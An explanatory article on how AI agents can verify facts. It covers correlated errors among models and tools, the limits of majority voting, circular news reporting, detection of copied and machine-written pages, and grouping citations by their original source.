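| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal (2026) | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python (2026) | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust (2026) | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' programs, but in Pascal and Rust they still failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The observed counts in the three languages are almost equal, which suggests that mostly the same inputs caused failures in all of them. Asking an agent to rewrite a calculation in another programming language may therefore be a weak check on the calculation's logic.

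### Language models as checkers

An agent can also ask a second language model to check an answer. How much this helps depends partly on how often the two models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

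On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, which mostly had ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these connections.

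Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Still, an agent checking an answer has the same problem whether the models share training data or the question is misleading.

A calculation shows how much protection remains. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly.

- If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, an answer on which they agree is right 98% of the time.
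- If they pick the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both err, that falls to 96%.
- If, in addition, the second model errs on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, it falls to 91%.

So agreement reduces the chance of error from 20% to 9% in the last case, where an agent that assumed independence would expect 2%.

Tools from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement that the two were directly connected. They also tested models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. This overrating was greatest for models from the judge's own company.

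### Voting on facts

Even many votes may add little. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave five open models from three families yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training. Each model answered each question 25 times, and the researchers combined the answers by five methods, including simple majority and votes weighted by the model's stated confidence. They also pooled the answers of all five models, for 125 votes per question. No method consistently beat a single answer, and on events after training every method did about as well as guessing.

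The sets were small, with 100 questions in three of them and 35 in the set on expert knowledge. On the factual questions, taking the majority of 25 votes raised the smaller GPT-OSS model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but left the larger one's at 80%. Each majority figure is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the experiment can't rule out modest gains. It does rule out the accuracy of more than 99% that a majority would reach if the 25 votes were independent and each had a 74% chance of being right.

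Single answers to the expert questions were right less than 30% of the time, and when accuracy is below 50%, taking a majority vote tends to lower it further. These questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, which includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary questions.

Mathematics problems are more revealing because they have many possible wrong answers. On 53% of the questions that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models a string of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, the correlation between some pairs of models still reached 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, since there was nothing to know, but a shared tendency to pick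 certain letters could.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports more hopeful results. One strong model wrote 12 candidate answers to each question, and the paper compared methods of choosing among them. Choosing by agreement across different models worked better than taking the first model's most frequent answer on all seven benchmarks, by 20 percentage points on one and by 0.5 to 7.2 points on the others. It also worked better than using a single model as the checker.

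The two results are compatible, because agreement is weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions. These have only one wrong answer, so any two models that are wrong will agree. That makes them a hard test of agreement, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable setting for voting. On questions with many possible answers, wrong answers vary more when they come from different models. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence for an agent checking a revenue figure, provided the models aren't prone to the same mistake.

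Denisov-Blanch and colleagues expect better results from systems that bring in something new, such as retrieved documents, program output, human feedback, or separately trained models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* similarly recommends that organisations with several AI agents use human review and rule-based checks alongside judges with different training. A rule that rejects any quarterly figure larger than the annual one is crude, but it won't make the same mistakes as a language model.

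### When a tool repeats the model's own mistake

An agent's own model also checks a tool's output by comparing it with the result it expected. This check works badly when the tool makes the same error the model would have made. Suppose an agent has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a faulty calculator returns 137. A quick check of the last digit would catch a result of 138, but not 137, because its last digit is correct. If 137 is also the model's most likely wrong answer, comparing the result with the model's expectation won't expose the error either.

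Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much more often models accept a wrong answer when it matches their own usual error. They had nine open models answer each arithmetic problem 48 times without help to find each model's most common wrong answer. Then they told the model that a tool or a user had produced either that answer or another wrong answer that differed from the truth by a similar amount and matched it on the last-digit check. All nine models accepted their own usual error more often. Gemma-4-31B, which was generally best at rejecting wrong answers, accepted its usual error 65.4% of the time and the comparable errors 6.4% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their usual errors 99% of the time and the comparable errors about 65% of the time.

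Some of this is reasonable. Bayes' rule also says that a report should be more convincing if the reader already thought it likely. Kawada and Kellis describe the process with a formula, which for the odds between the tool's answer and the right answer comes to

log(final odds) = w × log(initial odds) + t.

Here t is how strongly the tool's message pushes the model toward the answer it contains, and w is the weight of the model's initial leaning. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1. In the nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, and it was lower when the answer came from a tool than when it came from a user.

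Suppose w is 0.4 and the model initially gives the right answer odds of 9 to 1 over a wrong one. A message supporting the wrong answer would need odds of more than 2.4 to 1 in its favour to make it the more likely answer, compared with 9 to 1 if w were 1. But if the model initially gives the wrong answer better odds, the message has nothing to overcome. On the problems studied, the usual error was initially more likely than the right answer in 77% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

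An instruction to investigate conflicts doesn't help here, because there are none. The agent needs to check the answer by a different method. Working backwards from 137, it would subtract 15 to get 122, then divide by 4 to get 30.5, not 28.

The check must also affect what the agent does. Kawada and Kellis asked 12 models to judge faulty solutions to logic puzzles, each breaking at least one of the puzzle's conditions. When they could write out their working, 11 of the models rejected at least 90% of these solutions. But when the same solutions were offered as suggestions while the models were solving the puzzles, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3-32B had rejected all of the faulty solutions, but adopted all of them when solving the puzzles. These models have at most 70 billion parameters and mostly wrote very little before answering, so stronger agents may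 do better. But software that runs the check separately and blocks any answer that fails doesn't rely on the model to act on its own verdict.

The same work gives a rule for when a fallible tool is worth consulting at all. Let G be the model's accuracy without the tool, R its accuracy when the tool is right, and W its accuracy when the tool is wrong. If R is greater than W, consulting the tool raises accuracy only if the tool is right more often than

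(G − W)/(R − W).

A tool that helps a weak model can make a stronger one less accurate. On the hardest problems, seeing a near-miss wrong answer raised the models' accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On another group of problems, which the models got right 76.3% of the time alone, it lowered their accuracy to 22.4%. If a right answer from the tool would raise accuracy on that second group to 95%, the tool would have to be right more than 74% of the time to be worth using.

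### When two tools disagree

An agent that finds two different answers should first check that they answer the same question. One revenue figure may cover nine months and the other three, or one may include a business the company has sold. Both can then be right, and the agent needs to choose the one the lender asked for.

The size of the gap can suggest what went wrong. If one number is a thousand times the other, somebody has probably confused thousands with millions. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and bookkeepers use this to find typing errors. The news site's $412 million and the release's $421 million differ by $9 million. That doesn't prove that someone swapped digits, or show which figure is right, but the agent should check for a typing error before looking for a difference in accounting.

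When two calculations or chains of reasoning disagree, the agent can look for the first step where they differ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) describes a system that arranges several agents' reasoning as a tree, finds where the branches separate, and compares the evidence at those points instead of counting votes. It also trains its judge on cases where the majority was wrong. Across five ways of organising the agents, the system improved accuracy by up to 5% over a majority vote and up to 3% over a language model that judged the answers directly.

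If the agent can't find the cause of a disagreement, it can weigh the tools by how often each has been right. Suppose one tool is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their errors are independent, and wrong answers rarely match. When they disagree, the first is right 73% of the time, the second 19%, and neither 8%. Choosing the first tool's answer is sensible, but the agent should be less sure of it than before it consulted the second tool.

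A third tool can break the tie if it doesn't share a likely cause of error with either of the first two. A search product that uses the first tool's index would probably give the same answer as the first tool, whether or not that answer is correct. It would be even better for the agent to open the earnings release.

Sometimes no further check is available in time. Knight and Leveson describe two 1980s systems that each ran two separately written programs and didn't try to decide which was right when they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, if the two programs controlling the wing flaps differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay and backup procedures took over. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. An agent with two revenue figures that it can't decide between can do much the same by leaving the cell empty and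 giving the user both numbers.

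## How often do separate web pages rest on one original source?

Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. That figure covers only news and leaves out substantially reworded copies, which are harder to detect and which language models have made much easier to produce.

### How one origin becomes many pages

A news agency sells one story to many outlets, which can print it whole, shorten it, or put a local reporter's name above it. Newspapers with a common owner also share articles. Through syndication, producers of columns or radio reports license them to outlets they don't own. Aggregators republish articles from other sites.

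The company or ministry that writes a press release sends it to many newsrooms at once, so two newspapers can print the same claim without either having seen the other's article. These routes often combine. An agency may write its story from a press release, so a paper that uses the release and a paper that uses the agency's story share one original source.

In research, several papers may analyse one dataset and inherit the same flaw, such as a survey that interviewed the wrong people.

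A language model can also turn one article into dozens of differently worded ones. The rewrites keep the claim but lose the phrases that would show where it came from, and the model may add errors.

Encyclopedias and news outlets sometimes copy from each other. This can produce circular reporting, in which a copied claim comes back to its original source and looks like confirmation. This happened with the release date of the Casio F-91W, a digital watch that came out in 1989.

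1. In 2009 somebody changed the watch's Wikipedia article to give 1991 as the release year.
2. In 2011 the BBC repeated the wrong year in an article.
3. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989, but Wikipedia's editors found the error hard to remove, because the BBC is usually a reliable source.
4. In 2019 KSNV, a television station in Las Vegas, reported on the case as an example of circular reporting. Wikipedia then restored 1989 and cited KSNV's article.

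Between 2011 and 2019, an agent that looked up the watch would have found an encyclopedia and a national broadcaster in agreement.

Within months, a newspaper can repeat a claim from Wikipedia and a Wikipedia editor can cite the newspaper to support it. In 2014 an anonymous editor wrote on Wikipedia that the comedian Dave Gorman had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When others questioned this, an editor cited a newspaper article that was published after the claim appeared on Wikipedia. Gorman later denied the story on television.

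### Counting copies in the news

Metales and colleagues drew their articles at random from CC-News, a public archive, and the sample covered 6,877 outlets. A program matched 37,705 articles to near-copies at other outlets and joined them into 12,243 groups. Most groups covered only two outlets, but 165 covered more than ten. Even if every group includes the original, about 25,000 articles, or one in eight of the sample, were copies.

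The true share was probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive. If an article had one copy elsewhere in the archive, the sample had only a 28% chance of including that copy. With four copies, the chance of including at least one rose to 73%. The program therefore had a good chance of finding widely reprinted stories, but missed most articles that only one other outlet had copied.

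To find out why the articles matched, the researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Syndicated material from other producers | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| One outlet's article republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

Only 42% of the 123 genuine copies are agency stories, so an agent that looked only for agency credits could miss more than half of the copies.

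All 27 false matches came from standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. When the researchers removed every line that appeared in at least 20 articles, 116 of the 119 pairs that still matched were genuine. The share of articles with a near-copy stayed at 18.9%.

An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs, including some that the program hadn't linked, without seeing the drafts. They chose the same label for 84 pairs, and for all 100 they agreed on whether one source lay behind both articles.

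Press releases probably matter more than eight pairs suggest, because journalists often reword them. An older study, *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008), used a slower method that could detect rewording. It compared 2,207 domestic news items from five British national newspapers, published during two weeks of 2006, with agency stories, publicity material and other media.

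They found that 30% of the items repeated material from agencies or other media almost word for word, and another 19% depended largely on such material. But the newspapers credited only 1% of items to an agency and 72% to a named journalist. Nearly one in five items came mainly or wholly from publicity material. One *Times* story about a George Cross, a British bravery award, repeated a Ministry of Defence press release almost verbatim.

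Lewis and colleagues counted only publicity material they could trace, so they probably underestimated its use. They may have overestimated the use of agency copy, since a journalist and an agency could have got the same quotations separately from the same source. The researchers thought this unlikely, because most journalists read the agency's version of a story first. Reporters at one agency, the Press Association, also complained of writing up to ten stories a day, which made them depend on ready-made material too.

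The British figure of 49% and the later 18.9% measure different things. Lewis and colleagues could recognise an agency story even if only one newspaper had printed it, and they counted stories that had borrowed most of their content rather than all of it. Metales and colleagues needed two near-identical articles in their sample to detect copying. Their count includes thousands of outlets, while the British study covered five newspapers twenty years ago.

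### How the program recognised a copy

Comparing 200,000 articles in full would mean checking about 20 billion pairs, so Metales and colleagues used a standard shortcut. Their program took the first 2,000 characters of each article and listed every run of five words, called a shingle. For example, "Revenue rose to $412 million in the third quarter" has nine words and therefore five shingles, from "revenue rose to $412 million" to "million in the third quarter".

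The Jaccard similarity of two articles is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. The program treated two articles as copies if their estimated similarity was 0.6 or more.

A method called MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two articles with little computation. A hash function turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each article. Each distinct shingle across the two articles is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the articles' smallest numbers match if and only if both contain that shingle. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. The program repeated this with 64 hash functions, so if 48 of the 64 numbers match, the estimated similarity is 0.75. It then avoided most comparisons by sorting the articles so that it compared only those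 with some matching numbers.

The choice of threshold had little effect. The program linked 19.9% of articles at a threshold of 0.5 and 17.4% at 0.7.

To see what the program would miss, the researchers made two kinds of copy from 200 articles. For the first, they edited each article as a client newspaper might, removing the agency credit and first line and cutting the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these copies to their originals. For the second, they told phi4, a small Microsoft language model, to rewrite each story in its own words while keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of these rewrites to their originals, nor any of those made by two other models.

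Rewriting easily defeats the method. A 300-word text has 296 shingles, and changing one word in the middle removes five of them and creates five new ones. After 15 changes, spread evenly, the two versions share 221 of 371 distinct shingles, a similarity just below 0.6, so changing one word in twenty is enough to escape detection. phi4 changed far more than that, and its rewrites had a median similarity of 0.04.

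### Looking for new names and numbers

A rewrite usually keeps the names, dates and amounts of the original, while a reporter who gathers information separately tends to find new ones. Metales and colleagues used this difference to build a second test. If E(o) is the set of such items in an earlier report and E(r) the set in a later one, the novelty of the later report is

novelty = (number of items in E(r) that are not in E(o)) / (number of items in E(r)).

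The sets also include quotations, although these did not help. The test treats the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4.

Suppose an agency story about the machinery maker contains five items: the company's name, its chief executive, $412 million, the third quarter and Tuesday. The test would treat four later reports as follows.

| Later report | New items | Novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
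| A machine rewrite that changes Tuesday to Wednesday | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | Copy |
| A reporter's own account of the results meeting, with the finance director, a bank, a growth rate and the value of new orders | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | Separate |
| A newspaper's version of the agency story, with a rival firm, the company's home city and last year's revenue added from its archive | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | Separate |
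| A report with the same items, except that revenue is $421 million | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | Copy |

The test gets the last two wrong. The newspaper took its revenue figure from the agency, and the new items hide this. The final report contradicts the agency, so the agent needs to see it most, but a program that kept only the earliest report in each group would discard it. Metales and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a contradiction from a repetition.

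The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 81% and 90% of those by the other two models. When the researchers told phi4 to add plausible invented details, the test caught 74% of its rewrites.

The test did much worse on ordinary journalism. The researchers collected 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event but had little wording in common. Two of the researchers labelled the pairs without seeing the test's scores, and agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports of one event and that the articles in another 63 pairs shared a source. The test wrongly flagged one of the independent pairs, but it caught only 11 of the 63 same-source pairs, or 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would have caught 30% of them, while wrongly flagging five of the independent pairs.

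Shared wording was a better clue. Given one same-source pair and one independent pair, ranking them by shared shingles would put the same-source pair first about 90% of the time, compared with 61% to 63% for tests based on names and numbers. But all these pairs had similarities below 0.2, so the usual threshold of 0.6 would have linked none of them.

The labels also suggest how much the main count left out. Of the 163 pairs that the labellers classed as either independent or same-source, 39% shared a source despite different wording. The researchers chose pairs with similar titles and several names in common, which may have raised that percentage, so it doesn't apply to news in general.

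### Duplicates in what agents retrieve

More recent work shows duplication well beyond the news. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a test for search agents from a fixed collection of 553 million documents, originally assembled to train language models. Using shingles and MinHash with a threshold of 0.7, they found that 39.6% of the documents had at least one exact or near duplicate. Only 3.04% had an exact one, so a search for identical text would have missed more than nine tenths of the affected documents.

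Many of the most duplicated texts, such as navigation headers and single-word pages, were useless to an agent. Duplicates were less prominent among documents that helped to answer the test questions. After collecting relevant documents by other means, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues searched for further copies of them, and the copies they found made up 6.7% of the final set. The total share of duplicates in that set could be higher, since the documents collected earlier may include copies of one another.

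A search system can also create repetition. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes indexes that store the same passage under several identifiers. Systems that combine keyword search with search by meaning can return one document twice, once from each method.

Some AI search tools return a copy instead of the original. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s (CJR's) *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes tests from February 2025 in which researchers gave eight tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the source. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of ten excerpts from the *Texas Tribune*. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects pages for it. In an earlier test, CJR found ChatGPT linking to a plagiarised version of a *New York Times* article.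 These products have changed since, but an agent may still end up with copies because blocking can stop it from opening the original.

### Machine-written pages

Search tools now often cite text that a language model wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the text of 19,154 cited pages and ran it through an AI-writing detector, which flagged about 16% of the pages. The share ranged from 7.3% of ChatGPT's sources to 27.8% of Copilot's.

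Allaham and Diakopoulos treat these figures as a lower bound. When they tried the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed 31%. They also couldn't extract text from about a quarter of the cited pages, some of which were PDFs or images.

Estimates for the web as a whole vary with the method. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the sites best connected to the rest of the web and 27.5% on the least connected, such as small-business sites. They also cite a study of American newspapers that detected AI use in about 9% of articles from summer 2025, mostly at small local outlets.

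By contrast, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI writing in only 10% of a sample of English pages from July 2026. They counted the pages that one detector flagged, without correcting for its errors, which probably explains part of the difference. The share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these aren't a random selection.

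None of these studies measured copying. A company can use a language model to write up its own data, and people plagiarise without one. But a model's text about an event isn't a first-hand account, so its facts must come from the prompt, retrieved pages or training data, unless they are made up. If two sites ask the same model about the machinery maker, they may publish the same mistake without having used any page in common. Comparing their pages with others won't reveal that the mistake came from the model.

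### What a news sample from 2019 can tell an agent today

The CC-News count shows that reprinting was already common before chatbots. Agencies still sell stories and newspaper groups still share them, so an agent that finds a dozen articles about a news event should expect some of them to come from the same source.

The 18.9% figure can't show whether copying has since increased. Outlets that once pasted in agency stories can now have a language model reword them, and the program would no longer detect the copying. Repeating the count today could therefore give a lower figure even if outlets copied more. The sample also contains only English news, so it gives no rate for company websites, product reviews or stock-data pages.

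An average over all articles also doesn't show what an agent will find when it researches one claim. If an archive held 95 stories that each appeared at one outlet and one story that appeared at 25, about a fifth of its articles would have a copy elsewhere. But an agent would find 25 versions of the widely published story and no copies of any other. To know how much support the machinery maker's $412 million figure has, the agent must trace the three pages that gave it back to their sources.

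## Can an agent find out that its sources share an origin?

Sources that make the same unusual mistake have probably copied it. Bara proved that matching answers to a single question can't show whether one source copied another. An agent has more evidence when the sources have answered several questions. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) introduced a method that uses shared mistakes to find copiers and reduce the weight of their votes.

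### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

In one example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source A lists all five employers correctly. Sources D and E copied from C, and E miscopied one entry.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
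| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because each of C's mistakes receives three votes.

C and D give the same wrong employer for three researchers, which independent sources would seldom do because there are many possible wrong answers. A and B also agree on three researchers, but their shared answers are all right, and two careful sources would often agree on those without copying.

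Suppose an independent source is wrong 20% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong employers. A copier takes 80% of its entries from the other source and finds the rest itself. For any one researcher, the chances are:

| What two sources give | If they are independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | × 1.2 |
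| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | × 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | ÷ 5 |

If the agent initially thinks there is a 20% chance that one of any two sources copies the other, the odds of copying start at 1 to 4. C and D share two right answers and three wrong ones, which raises the odds to more than 23,000 to 1 in favor of copying. A and B share three right answers and disagree twice, which lowers the probability of copying to under 2%.

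Let e be an independent source's error rate, n the number of equally likely wrong answers, and c the share of its entries that a copier copies. A shared right answer multiplies the odds that one source copied the other by 1 + ce/(1 − e), a shared wrong answer by 1 − c + cn/e, and a disagreement by 1 − c.

A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying if many people make it. If one wrong answer accounted for half of all mistakes, finding it in two sources would raise the odds of copying only about eightfold.

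### Reweighting the votes

These calculations assume that the agent already knows which answers are right. Dong and colleagues' method does not require this. It first estimates copying from how much the sources agree, then uses those estimates to weight the sources' votes. It treats the winning answers as right, estimates the copying again, and repeats until the results settle.

To weight the votes for an answer, the program takes the sources that gave it one at a time. The first gets a full vote. Each later source gets a vote equal to the chance that it didn't copy the answer from any earlier one, which is the product of

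1 − c × (probability of copying)

over all the earlier sources.

In the first round, the program puts the probability of copying at 0.99 for each pair among C, D and E, and at 0.87 for A and B. With c at 0.8, the votes for Washington as Halevy's employer are 1 from C, 0.21 from D and 0.04 from E, or 1.25 in total. Google gets 1 from A and 0.30 from B, or 1.30 in total, so it wins narrowly even though three sources named Washington. Once the program treats Google as right, the answers that A and B share no longer suggest copying, so their probability of copying falls to 0.18 and Google's total rises to about 1.85.

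This corrects the answers for Dewitt and Halevy but not for Carey, where BEA gets 1.25 votes and UC Irvine and AT&T get one each. A fuller version of the method also gives more weight to sources that seem accurate, and it correctly chooses UC Irvine from the fourth round on. But estimating accuracy without checking for copying can make the results worse, because copies agree with one another and so look accurate. In one set of simulations with many copiers, that approach did worse than a simple majority vote.

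Dong and colleagues also tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often gave different authors for the same book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote gave the right list of authors for 71% of them. Accounting for copying raised this to 83%, and also accounting for accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89%. Being copied often was not a sign of quality, since a majority vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right for 58% of the books.

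The method has trouble detecting sites that copy an accurate source, because they share few mistakes with it. This matters for the machinery maker. If a news agency is nearly always right, the sites that reprint it will look like accurate, independent sources, but when the agency swaps two digits, they will all repeat the error. People who want to deceive the program can exploit this. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, 1,000 liars who copied one another completely could not overturn a single true answer. But four liars succeeded when one of them was right about everything else and the other three copied 80% of that liar's other entries and filled in the rest at random.

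### Grouping citations by evidence root

An agent researching one question seldom has hundreds of entries from each source, but it has the text of the pages, which may contain a credit or a link. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a language-model judge uses such clues to group an answer's citations by evidence root.

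The judge receives the question, the pages that the agent retrieved, and the answer with its citations. For each cited page, it assesses where the support for the main claim ultimately comes from (the root). Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on one press release share a root, as do several queries to one dataset. Separate interviews, measurements or datasets count as different roots, even if they concern the same event. A page that only summarises other reports has no root of its own.

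The instructions list nearly identical wording, credits to the same source, and identical quotations or numbers as signs of a shared origin. The reasoning of Dong and colleagues suggests that identical numbers should be weak evidence of a shared origin if independent sources would all get the number right, as with the year a war ended. They are stronger evidence when independent results would vary, since two separate surveys would rarely both find that 37.4% of firms had raised prices.

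Zhao and colleagues found that counting websites instead of roots made this check useless, since almost every answer passed.

Zhao and colleagues used their six-step decision tree to audit 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had already passed the service's own check for correctness. The third step checks for independence. The judge stops at the first step an answer fails and labels the answer with that step's number, from 1 to 6. An answer that passes every step gets a 7.

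| Step | What the answer must do | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing page on the right subject for its main claim | 23 |
| 2 | Support the claim with at least two cited sources | 4 |
| 3 | Have at least two evidence roots behind those sources | 85 |
| 4 | Acknowledge any serious conflict among the sources | 32 |
| 5 | If the sources agree, keep their qualifications; if they conflict, state which supports which position | 25 |
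| 6 | Weigh conflicting sources by authority, date and consistency | 2 |
| – | Passed every step | 85 |

The 85 answers that failed the third step make up 33.2% of the total and 37% of those that cited at least two supporting sources. They are cases of false corroboration, where several citations appear to give independent support but share an origin. A check for citations alone would have passed them.

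Since the audit included only answers that had passed the correctness check, it can't show whether false corroboration makes an answer more likely to be wrong. It also covers one service and mostly Chinese text. But other models had the same problem. When three of them wrote answers from the same search results, between 52% and 84% of their answers failed one of the first three steps, compared with 44% of Yuanbao's. Nobody had screened the other models' answers for correctness, so the comparison is rough.

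### Can a language model judge independence?

Ordinary answers rarely reach the last steps of the tree, so Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,160 cases that cover every outcome. They started with real questions and search results, added pages where a case needed an independent source or a conflict, and rewrote the answer to produce the intended result.

At first, a simple rule based on length, date format and tidy text found 90.5% of the added pages with no false alarms, so a model could have guessed many labels without comparing any evidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore matched the added pages to the style of the others and put the same number in every case. Three language models then checked the labels, and human experts decided which cases to keep.

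Models without special training gave the exact label in 21.9% (Gemma-4-31B) to 86.6% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of cases. Longer reasoning helped some models but hurt others. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 52.9% to 41.6% when the model moved from medium to high reasoning effort.

Training raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 38.3% to 83.9%. The trained model was nearly as accurate as GLM-5.3-Flash and wrote less than a sixth as much text per case, so it is practical for checking large numbers of answers. Its training cases used different questions from the benchmark but were built by the same process, so it may do less well on ordinary answers.

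### Training a model to use its evidence better

Zhao and colleagues then used the small judge to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write better-supported answers. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after training. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

Most of this gain came from answers that began to cite at least two supporting sources. The number of answers that failed one of the first two steps fell from 228 to 24, while the number that failed on independence rose from 123 to 172, presumably because many answers that had cited nothing useful now cited several pages with the same origin. Even so, among answers that reached the independence step, the share that failed it fell from 43% to 35%.

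The training kept the search results fixed, so the model learned to use evidence but not to look for it. If all the pages it received shared an origin, it couldn't search for one with a different origin, and no honest answer could score above 3. The training also didn't reward correct answers, so the higher labels don't show that more of the answers were right.

The order of the labels is a problem for questions that one document can settle. Suppose a user asks what revenue the machinery maker reported. An answer that cites only the earnings release gets a 2, while an answer that cites five articles retelling the release gets a 3. Training on these labels could teach a model to add redundant citations to answers that are already well supported.

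### Tracing a claim upstream

Unlike this judge, an agent that is still searching can open more pages. In the revenue case, the blog links to the business news site, the news site credits the agency, and the agency's story mentions the company's earnings release. By following these references, the agent would learn that the pages share an origin and find that the release gives $421 million, not $412 million.

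Dates help when there are no links. A page can't have copied an article that didn't exist yet, so if the stock-data page showed $412 million before the agency published its story, the figure must have come from somewhere else. The agent should compare when the figure first appeared on each page, since a site may show only the date of its latest update. Even then, the earliest page the agent finds may be a copy of one it hasn't found.

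Distinctive errors can be evidence that pages share a source, even when they don't credit one. If the news site and the stock-data page both misspell the chief executive's name in the same way, they probably used the same material. An agent can find such errors by comparing the pages with the release, which is another reason to open the primary document early.

Reading the release carefully is usually more useful than finding five retellings of it, which can't correct the release and can each introduce new mistakes. The agent can check the period, units and footnotes in the release itself. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports by 14 language models and found that more searching made citations less accurate. It recommends understanding sources in depth over covering many of them.

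Tracing is easier to automate for academic papers, which list their references, than for news articles and company pages, which seldom identify their sources as clearly. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) describes a system in which a language model follows citations from paper to paper and checks at each step whether the evidence supports the original claim.

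### How often agents look for the original

No study here directly measures how often agents trace a claim to its root, but several suggest that they often don't. Many agents cite pages without opening them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that OpenAI's Luna opened 9% to 19% of the links it cited and OpenAI's Sol opened 16% to 30%, depending on the set of questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 fetched 1.1% to 3.5% of its cited links, and Opus 5.5 fetched 0.2% to 2.3%. The Anthropic figures probably understate how much those models read, because their search tool also returns encrypted page content that researchers can't inspect.

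*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave several models the same search results and found that they answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions without opening any page. Answers based only on search snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. Some of this difference may come from which questions led models to open pages.

Agents also tend to base their searches on their own ideas rather than on leads in the pages they read. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the key information in each search query to its first appearance. For every model tested, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from pages it had retrieved, and the share passed 60% later in the search. An agent that searches this way may read an article that credits a news agency and never look for the agency's original story.

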